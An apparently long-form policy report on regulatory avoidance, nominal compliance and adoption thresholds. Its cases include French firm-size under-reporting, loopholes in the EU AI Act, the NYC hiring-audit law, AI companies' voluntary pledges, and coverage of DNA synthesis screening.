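On this account, bunching is avoidance, because a company that really has 49 employees breaks no rule. Garicano and colleagues doubted that companies lying about their size could explain much of the bunching. Workers are hard to hide, lying to the authorities carries heavy penalties, and in 2009 France had about one inspector for every 100 companies with ten or more employees.

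Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* by recalculating each company's size from payroll records. French employers file these records for each employee, and mistakes in them can lead to large fines. When the researchers applied the tax return's definition of company size to the records, the spike at 49 disappeared.

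Most companies of every size reported a slightly wrong number, so some of the mismatch was innocent. But the share that reported too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Careless bookkeeping would also not explain why understating the workforce by one became more common at exactly 50 employees, understating it by two at exactly 51, and so on.

Companies could declare a false headcount on their tax returns because nobody had much reason to check it. The headcount does not directly affect the tax bill, an error in it brings no tax penalty, and labour inspectors use other definitions of size. Yet the declared figure is often the only one the public can see, so a union looking for companies that ought to have a works council would probably rely on it. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of companies that had a works council, or had at least tried to elect one,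 rose from around 25% to 60% when the declared workforce passed 49, but hardly changed when the actual workforce passed 49.

The two teams disagree about the payroll data. Garicano and colleagues also saw a break at 50 in payroll headcounts, though it was less clear, and argued that their cost estimate did not depend on the spike alone. The evidence on works councils supports Askenazy and colleagues, because it is hard to see why the councils would follow the declared number so closely if it were accurate. Much of what looked like lawful avoidance was probably evasion with almost no chance of detection (p close to zero). France already had records similar to the third-party reports that make tax evasion so difficult in Denmark, but the authorities did not use them to enforce these duties.

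This also affects estimates of what the rules cost. Garicano and colleagues estimated a loss of 3.4% of GDP if wages cannot fall freely and 1.3% if they can. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), the working paper behind their brief, Askenazy and colleagues argue that the cost may be smaller, because such estimates assume that companies above the threshold comply. In *Size Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (2014), Gourio and Roys had already explained the same spike with a much lighter burden, which they estimated as a one-time cost of about a year's salary plus a payroll tax of 0.04%. A spike below a threshold is good evidence that companies want to appear small, but it does not by itself show how much the rule costs them.

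The companies that under-reported were not clearly worse than companies of similar size that reported 50 or more employees. Their economic performance was weaker, but their finances were stronger, and they grew about as fast afterwards. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that some managers wanted to postpone the administrative costs, while others disliked sharing control with employees. The comparison did not cover how the companies treated their workers, and a company without a works council might be hiding poor treatment.

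### Lawful ways round the AI Act

The AI Act contains many such boundaries, including the compute threshold for general-purpose models. Yew and colleagues call profiting from a law's loopholes "avoision" and sort it into three tiers by how much of the Act a company escapes.

A company could first argue that it is outside the Act's scope and therefore has no duties under it. It could claim that its product does not meet the legal definition of an AI system or has no relevant connection to the EU market. Legislators extended the law to some companies abroad partly to prevent circumvention, according to a recital, which is an explanatory passage at the start of the Act.

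In the second tier, a company accepts that the law covers AI like its own but claims an exemption. The Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and it relaxes the rules for open-source releases. Legislators hoped these exemptions would bring benefits such as shared knowledge and more competition. Yew and colleagues worry that companies could use the exemptions without providing much of either, for instance by classing commercial work as research and publishing little of it.

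The exemptions have limits. The one for open-source systems does not cover high-risk uses, and the one for open-source models waives only some duties and excludes models with systemic risk. Courts may also reject a strained claim to an exemption. In the United States, several companies and institutions accused of infringing patents lost after arguing that their revenue-earning work was experimental.

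At the third tier, a company accepts that it has duties under the Act but tries to qualify for a category with lighter duties. The duties vary with the type of product, its level of risk and the company's role in the supply chain. Education is a high-risk area, for example, so a system built for schools carries heavy obligations. A general-purpose model that schools happen to use may carry fewer, which gives a company a reason to describe its product as general-purpose. A company also has a reason to avoid being classed as a provider, because a provider has more duties than a business that only uses the system. Under the EU's data protection law, Microsoft has argued that a school, not Microsoft, was responsible for telling students about the use of their data.

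Carmakers have long chosen between categories in this way. Chrysler designed a 2001 model to qualify as a light truck under US environmental rules, which were less burdensome for light trucks than for passenger cars.

Leaving the Act's scope saves a company the most, because it removes the whole compliance cost. It may also be the riskiest course if a court rules that the Act still applies, because a company that thought it had no duties will probably have met none of them. Moving to a lighter category saves less, but the company would have less to correct if a court rejected the move.

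It is uncertain how common any of this will be. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of it in 2025, which is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the law was new and companies had little reason to rearrange their business around high-risk duties that were still years away. No court had interpreted the Act, so some of the arguments that Yew and colleagues foresee may turn out to be implausible.

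Avoidance can also be hard to distinguish from the response that legislators wanted. A company that redesigns a product to put it in a lower-risk category may have made it safer. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation.

Companies can also avoid rules by exploiting differences between countries' laws, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies face a trade-off between this arbitrage and the fragmentation of rules. This trade-off may lead small groups of countries with similar interests to harmonise their laws, although national rivalry discourages it.

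Yew and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, detailed technical standards and risk assessments by independent third parties. Under the Act, companies do much of the classification themselves, much like the French employers who declared their own headcounts. The legislators expected outside assessors to do more eventually, but limited their role at first because too few had the necessary experience.

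## How do adopters comply in name only?

The number of adopters is only an upper limit on how many companies follow a rule, because a company can sign a pledge or fall under a law without changing what it does. In the formula for effective coverage, signatures help establish nominal coverage (s), but compliance (c) depends on what adopters do, which is usually much harder to see than a signature.

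### Why form and practice separate

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations have so many departments, policies and procedures that seem to have little effect on daily work. They argued that having the expected structures gives an organisation legitimacy. Courts, customers and officials see it as responsible and support it partly for that reason, even if the procedures achieve little.

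However, the expected structure often conflicts with the work, and an organisation that inspected itself closely would create a record of every conflict. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations avoid this by "decoupling" structure from practice. Such organisations keep the structure for outsiders to see, let staff work in whatever way is practical, and check as little as possible. They also make their goals vague. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them. Outsiders such as accreditors and government agencies often accept credentials at face value because that is easier than inspecting.

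Decoupling is less likely when customers can easily tell if a product is bad. Safety is much harder to judge, because a year without an accident may mean that a company's precautions worked or only that the company was lucky.

Organisations can comply in name only without being dishonest. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the good faith in decoupled organisations is "in no way fraudulent", and that people who publicly commit to a policy often work informally to make things turn out well. They took no position on whether these organisations do worse overall. Their essay is a theory illustrated with examples, so it gives a reason to expect nominal compliance but no estimate of how common it is.

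### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Better evidence comes from the US chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989 the US industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

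King and Lenox could test the programme because federal law requires many US factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners belong to the association. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers emergency action. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a chemical with a 5,000-pound threshold. Then they estimated how much a factory of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit each year. They classed a factory as dirty for its type if it emitted more than this.

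Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to be members, and members did not clean up faster than non-members. In the simpler comparisons, members improved more slowly. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that compared each company or factory with itself over time, but that analysis could draw only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

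The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members of Responsible Care improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them. Without data on non-members, it would have been hard to contradict members who cited their own falling emissions as proof that the programme worked.

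### Do weak performers join for cover?

A polluter could benefit from joining an industry self-regulation programme without changing its behaviour. If it had an accident, it could cite its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent. Membership also makes companies look alike, so outsiders find it harder to identify the bad ones. When this leads the worst companies to join, economists call it adverse selection. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) listed adverse selection among the main challenges for such programmes.

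The Responsible Care data support this explanation only weakly. The original members already belonged to the trade association and adopted the programme together, so their high emissions in 1990 do not show that they joined to hide their pollution. Companies that joined later are a better test, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join after 1990. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

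By 2002, the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Criticism can evidently lead an industry to accept outside checks. Determining whether members then cut their pollution faster would require another comparison with non-members.

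### New York's missing audits

Companies can also comply in name only with a law that carries penalties, especially if they decide for themselves whether it applies to them. New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. They must pay for a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, post a summary of the results online, and tell candidates about the tool.

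That autumn, 155 Cornell University students looked for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students and a follow-up survey found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

No audit could be found for about 95% of employers, but that does not show that all of them were breaking the law. Some employers do not use automated tools at all. Others may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where nobody can find it.

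An employer may also have decided that its tool falls outside the law. The city's definition covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they say they make decisions. An outsider cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

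Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an observer who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. The compliance rate cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many employers should have posted an audit. Of the 267 employers with New York vacancies, 14 posted audits, which would be 10% compliance if 140 of the 267 used covered tools and 70% if only 20 did.

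The published audits may also be unrepresentative. They divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. In US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, though it does not prove discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditing firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

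An employer may well save money by keeping a bad audit result secret. Local Law 144 does not forbid biased tools, but a published audit could help someone sue the employer under other discrimination laws. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

More audits have been published since. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits. They could not collect audits that employers kept private, so the public ones may still be unrepresentative.

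### Who checked the employers?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

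These 32 companies had all published audits, so they were among the employers that had visibly tried to comply. But a published audit does not prove full compliance, since the potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but complaints rarely reached it. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Applicants also can't complain about a tool unless they know it has assessed them, and the comptroller's office noted in its newsletter *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025) that they often don't know.

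The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first claim is weak, because a regulator that waits for complaints and loses most of them would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better reviews of audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to study why it received so few complaints.

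The department's approach may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a commissioner who favours tougher enforcement. But more enforcement overall may not reach employers that have decided the hiring law doesn't apply to them.

### Scoring AI companies against their pledges

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary AI commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and report publicly on safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what evidence the companies could show that they had kept these commitments.

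The study divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their coauthors.

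The 16 signatories scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, so including the nine later ones more than doubles the number of adopters but lowers the average score.

Some high scores are weak evidence of compliance. All 16 companies earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The score for information sharing would therefore be 100% if it counted memberships, but 12.5% if it counted companies with an arrangement to share something.

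Companies also scored an average of 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those without models that generate such content automatically received full marks. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%.

The lowest scores were for protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with that score might have excellent security that it hasn't disclosed.

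The study therefore measures disclosure more directly than conduct. A company with good but secret practices scores too low, while one that describes its practices too favorably could score too high, since the researchers did not inspect anything. They also gave credit for steps toward a commitment even when the company did other things that worked against it. The scores also don't show whether the pledges changed anything, because some companies would have tested their models anyway.

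The scores are nearly two years old, and companies have made new promises since. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but it is much harder to check whether the company ran the tests properly or would delay a profitable release because of the results. A score based on published frameworks would therefore have the same problem as counting signatures, unless it also covered how companies applied their frameworks.

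### Are weak pledges better than nothing?

The companies have some reasonable defences. Only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting, so a company could keep the others without publishing anything. Describing security measures in detail may help thieves, and a company may not be free to disclose what it has shared with a government. Some promises did not suit the companies that made them, such as protecting model weights at companies that largely do not develop models. Others were too vague to tell what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all of this, but they think most companies could disclose more without harming themselves. For every indicator on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

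Critics also worry that voluntary measures may delay binding ones. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use safety evaluations to direct regulators towards standards that the industry controls. They cite Anthropic's response to a proposed Californian law in 2024, in which the company argued against legislating too prescriptively too early because AI evaluation was immature. They do not claim that the evaluations are useless, and a test can be worth doing even if it helps a company argue against a law that would require it. The advice not to legislate too early could also be correct, so a company that gives it is not necessarily acting in bad faith.

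Even a weak pledge gives outsiders a standard to hold companies to. Wang and colleagues could compare 16 companies on 30 points because the companies had agreed to a common text. Voluntary rules also let companies try different methods before a government chooses one. The White House and several leading developers released a new voluntary commitment in October 2026. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step but noted that it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

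Responsible Care gives this defence some support, because researchers held the industry to its promise and the programme later became stricter. But checking the promise also needed data, and King and Lenox relied on emissions reports that the law required from both members and non-members. There was no comparable public record of what AI companies did inside their laboratories, so Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

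### What makes compliance real

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects US nuclear plants. The institute has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Nuclear power had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, which probably made cooperation easier.

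The programmes differ in whether outsiders can verify what a company has done, whether anyone independent checks, and whether failure costs the company anything:

| Programme | Act that outsiders can verify | Outside check | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Emissions were public, but the codes set no level | None required | Expulsion, which the association never used |
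| Local Law 144 | A posted audit, if the employer accepts that the law applies | An auditor the employer pays, and a city agency that missed many problems | Up to $1,500 a day, but enforcement was rare |
| White House AI pledges | Few, because much of the wording was vague | None built in | Mainly bad publicity |
| Nuclear institute | The condition of a plant, on inspection | The institute, backed by a federal regulator | A possible shutdown |

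A weakness in one column can undermine the others. New York's fines deterred little while the agency struggled to identify violations. An outside checker also needs to be independent of the company. Wright and colleagues cite air pollution research that found false data from both third-party auditors and the companies they audited. King and Lenox recommend "informed outsiders", who have enough access to judge a company's performance and no stake in the result.

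Wang and colleagues propose that future AI commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. Companies could then report, perhaps six months after signing, what they had done about each promise. For model weights, a company might promise to let an independent security firm try to steal them once a year and to give the results to a government agency, which would keep the details from thieves. The promise would be much harder to keep in name only if the agency could also suspend the company's public contracts for failing or refusing the test.

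## What share must adopt before a rule works?

The share that must adopt a safety rule before it works depends on how individual conduct combines to produce the harm. If 80% of a field complies, the rule might prevent four-fifths of the harm, all of it or almost none. The effectiveness threshold is the level of adoption at which a rule achieves its purpose. The self-sustaining threshold is the level beyond which others join without further pressure. A rule can reach either threshold without reaching the other. Companies that comply in name only don't help a rule reach its effectiveness threshold, but they may help it reach the self-sustaining threshold if other companies can see that they signed but not whether they comply.

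### How individual conduct adds up

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good, such as clean air, is the sum of what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest individual contribution, and under a best-shot rule it equals the largest. If three people contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, the group gets 16 units by summation, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule.

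Every tonne of greenhouse gas that an adopter cuts helps a little, so there is a threshold only when someone sets a target. Suppose adopters can halve their emissions and the target is to cut the world total by 30%. Without leakage, countries with 60% of emissions would have to take part. With a leakage rate of 14%, the average in models of carbon pricing, that share rises to about 70%.

In a weakest-link case, one party that doesn't adopt the rule can defeat it. If ten laboratories hold a dangerous design and nine guard it, a thief who knows about the tenth can still steal the design. Some people argue that frontier AI is a weakest-link case, because one reckless developer might be able to harm everyone.

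Guarding only some of the same ten laboratories can still reduce the risk of an accident. Suppose each unguarded laboratory has a 1% chance of losing the design in a given year. With none guarded, the chance of at least one loss is just under 10%, and guarding nine lowers it to 1%. Accidental harms tend to add up across laboratories because they can happen at any of them, even where someone causing deliberate harm would choose the least guarded one.

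Many cases fall in between. Arce and Sandler's *Transnational public goods* (2001) discusses "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. One of its examples is dikes. The lowest stretch lets the water in first, but higher walls elsewhere still limit the flood.

For a best-shot good, the share of adopters hardly matters. If one company finds a flaw in widely used software and publishes a repair, everyone can install it. But each company may wait for another to do the work. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply best-shot goods more severely than ordinary public goods, and weakest-link goods less severely. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with volunteers and found strong support.

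The cases that need the most adoption may also give people the best reason to adopt. Someone whose stretch of flood wall is the lowest can't rely on the neighbours for protection, and Hirshleifer used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. But the reasoning applies only to people who would suffer from the flood. A supplier that doubts the danger, or expects others to bear the damage, can be the weakest link without feeling any pressure to improve.

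### Harms that spread

Some harms pass from one victim to the next, as computer viruses do. Let R be the number of others that each victim infects when nobody takes precautions. If a share v of the population takes a precaution that protects completely, and everyone mixes evenly, each victim infects only R × (1 − v) others. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which means

v > 1 − 1/R

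The threshold is 50% when R = 2, 67% when R = 3 and 90% when R = 10. Above the threshold, even outsiders gain a good deal of protection, because outbreaks die out before reaching most of them. This is the most favourable case for partial adoption, since with R = 3 a rule can achieve nearly everything without the last third of the population.

The formula sets the threshold too low because it assumes that precautions always work, and they often fail. If a precaution works only 80% of the time, the threshold for R = 3 rises from 67% to 83%. If R = 5 and the precaution works 75% of the time, the required share is 107%, so even universal adoption would not stop the outbreak.

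Outsiders may also deal mainly with one another. Suppose R = 3 and 70% of the population adopts. With even mixing, each victim infects 0.9 others and the outbreak fades. But if 60% of an outsider's contacts are also outsiders, each infected outsider infects 1.8 other outsiders, and the outbreak grows among them. An outbreak can therefore grow in a group where hardly anyone has adopted, even if the national adoption rate is high.

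### A client who can try several providers

Screening is less forgiving, because a customer whom one provider refuses can go to another. Suppose that a share s of providers screens perfectly and the rest don't screen at all. A dangerous customer doesn't know which are which and picks at random. All of k tries fail with probability s^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − s^k

| Share of providers that screen | One try | Three tries | Ten tries |
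|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

At 80% coverage, screening stops four out of five customers who try once, but only about one in nine of those who try ten times. To keep the persistent customers' success rate below 5%, about 99.5% of providers would have to screen, which is all but one in a market of 200.

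The required share therefore depends on whom the rule is meant to stop. Coverage of 80% might work quite well against someone acting on impulse but be nearly useless against someone patient enough to try several providers. If the gaps are public knowledge, screening becomes a true weakest-link case, because a customer who knows of one provider that doesn't check can go straight to it, whatever the other providers do.

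These figures assume that a refusal has no consequences, which makes them too pessimistic for a system in which providers report suspicious orders. Let r be the chance that a refused customer is either caught or gives up. Each try then has three possible results: the customer succeeds (probability 1 − s), the refusal ends the attempt for good (s × r), or the customer tries again. For someone willing to continue indefinitely, the chance of eventual success is

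(1 − s) / (1 − s + s × r)

If r, the share of refusals that end the attempt, is zero, the customer is certain to succeed at any coverage below 100%. If half of all refusals end the attempt, the chance of success at 80% coverage falls to 33%. Reporting can reduce the chance of success more than a large increase in coverage does, because it stops the customer from trying again.

### The 80% figure in DNA synthesis

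The clearest practical case is the sale of synthetic DNA. Companies make it to order from a sequence the customer sends. Screening means comparing the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, verifying the customer's identity, and checking that they have a legitimate use for the DNA.

People who work on gene synthesis screening have long said that about 80% of the market already screens. The number goes back to November 2009, when five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. In their press release, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the companies estimated that together they had approximately 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

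The companies' share of capacity was soon reported as market share. The day after the announcement, *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009), in European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, reported that the five had 80% of the synthetic DNA market. Years later the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, still estimated the consortium's market share at 80% and concluded that about one in five orders probably went unscreened.

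Coverage was far lower as a share of companies than as a share of orders. The trade magazine GEN reported 40 to 50 gene synthesis companies worldwide around the time of the founding, so the five founders were only 10% to 13% of them. Others may have screened on their own. But the share of companies matters more than the share of orders when someone chooses a supplier at random.

Both the consortium and the industry have grown since 2009. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay for the Institute for Progress by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. The essay also describes current screening across the industry as inadequate to stop a determined buyer. An estimate that five companies made of their own capacity in 2009 is therefore poor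 evidence of how well screening works now.

### A US rule for federally funded buyers

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA that places duties on buyers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages and applies in full from October 2027.

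To qualify, a supplier must check its customers, screen their orders with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers and screening tools. After a violation, a researcher can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The violation can also count against their whole institution.

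The previous US framework, from 2024, also worked through research funding, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department. Under that framework, suppliers vouched for their own screening, and IFP reports that later tests found some of them did it badly. The new policy adds an outside check and a penalty, so it should improve the quality of compliance, c, more than nominal coverage, s.

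The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen them all but is not required to, and NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Yet the policy's designers probably worry more about other buyers than about researchers with federal grants, whose institutions already know who they are. The policy's effect on those other buyers depends largely on whether certified suppliers apply the same checks to every customer.

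Many of them might, because running two systems is a nuisance. The policy could also reach suppliers abroad that want American customers. IFP mentions a German company that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026) likewise argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the US market may spread screening to other countries without a treaty.

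Congress could extend the duty to all suppliers. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would regulate the industry. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as introduced on 31 August and still in committee. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. A law would also be harder to undo than the November policy, which a later president can revise. NIST's work under that policy also depends on funding.

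Support for a law is unusually broad. In June 2026 an open letter asked Congress to make screening of DNA orders and record-keeping mandatory. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make DNA. Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to support a law, because it would impose the same cost on competitors that don't.

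### How much would 80% achieve?

Sentinel Bio has set four goals for 2030. More than 80% of the companies that supply synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers. A malicious buyer should not easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. In realistic tests, 90% of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences. Synthetic DNA should stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get.

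Judging by the repeated-tries table, the first goal seems far too low. IFP responds that the weakest-link view counts only refusals and ignores deterrence and the chance of getting caught. Sentinel Bio worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model in which a malicious buyer may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or be refused and perhaps face the police. A buyer who is still free and willing can try again. In this model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% makes little difference, but the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%.

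The simple formula with reporting produces a similar but gentler curve. If half of all refusals end the attempt, raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the chance of eventual success by 6 percentage points, from 95% to 89%. Raising coverage from 80% to 90% lowers that chance by 15 points, from 33% to 18%. There is no threshold at 80%, and IFP itself calls the figure "more of a target than a threshold".

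The other goals matter as much as coverage does. If the suppliers that screen catch only 90% of dangerous orders, the chance of eventual success at 80% coverage is 44% instead of 33%. If the buyer also has an even chance of knowing a supplier that doesn't screen, the chance of success rises to 72%. These figures use invented values of r, and nobody knows the real one. IFP notes that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. That leaves no record of attempts from which to estimate how often a refusal would end one.

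IFP cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars, as evidence that partial coverage can deter. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. The example is a better argument for reporting and investigating suspicious DNA orders than for accepting 80% coverage. A professional thief steals many cars, and if 2% of cars carry a transmitter, someone who steals 100 has an 87% chance of taking at least one that does. But a person who needs dangerous DNA only once is more likely to get it with each further attempt, unless a failed order has serious consequences.

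It is also hard to keep buyers uncertain about which suppliers screen while checking that suppliers comply. A public list of suppliers that screen would reward them commercially and let outsiders hold them to their commitments, but IFP warns against one because it would reveal which suppliers are missing from it. Federally funded researchers, however, need a way to find out which suppliers hold a certificate under the new policy. A public list would leave some uncertainty, since an uncertified supplier may still screen. Confidential tests reported to a regulator would preserve more, but the public would have to trust the regulator.

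National mandates avoid part of this problem because a buyer must assume that any supplier in the country may screen. But the United States, China and the EU together have only about 69% of gene-length suppliers. Even with perfect laws in all three, reaching the 80% goal would depend on other countries and on suppliers that screen voluntarily.

The required share may also rise if screening becomes less effective, because the same percentage of suppliers would then provide less safety. In November 2026, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, for Sentinel Bio, that technical advances over the previous six months, including in AI agents, required changes to their screening strategy. They remained optimistic but acknowledged that screening could become less robust than they had hoped.

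### When adoption sustains itself

Whether a rule reaches any of these levels depends on how each actor responds to the choices of others. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the standard account, with riots as its main example. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person and they join too.

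In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one will riot even if nobody else does, one needs to see one other person rioting, one needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person who needs to see one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1.

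In mathematical form, let a(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

a(t + 1) = F[a(t)]

and participation stops growing when a = F(a). There can be several such stopping points, which is why a temporary push sometimes has permanent effects.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 companies will adopt a safety rule whatever the others do. Another 50 will adopt it once 30 companies have, 20 more will follow at 60, and the last 20 never will. Without intervention, adoption stays at 10. If a government persuades 15 of the group of 50 to join and then stops its efforts, they drop out again. If it persuades 20, adoption reaches 30, so the other 30 in that group join. That brings adoption to 60, and the next 20 companies bring it to 80. The government can then withdraw without losing anyone. The self-sustaining threshold is 30%, and voluntary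 adoption ends at 80%. That would be more than enough to stop a spreading harm with R = 3, but it is far too low to block a customer who can try ten providers.

Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer people's attitudes from what a group does. Low adoption of a safety rule may hide wide support among companies that are waiting for one another. But nobody can tell a company's threshold from its public statements, and the example shows that a single threshold can greatly change how many take part. The model also doesn't explain where thresholds come from.

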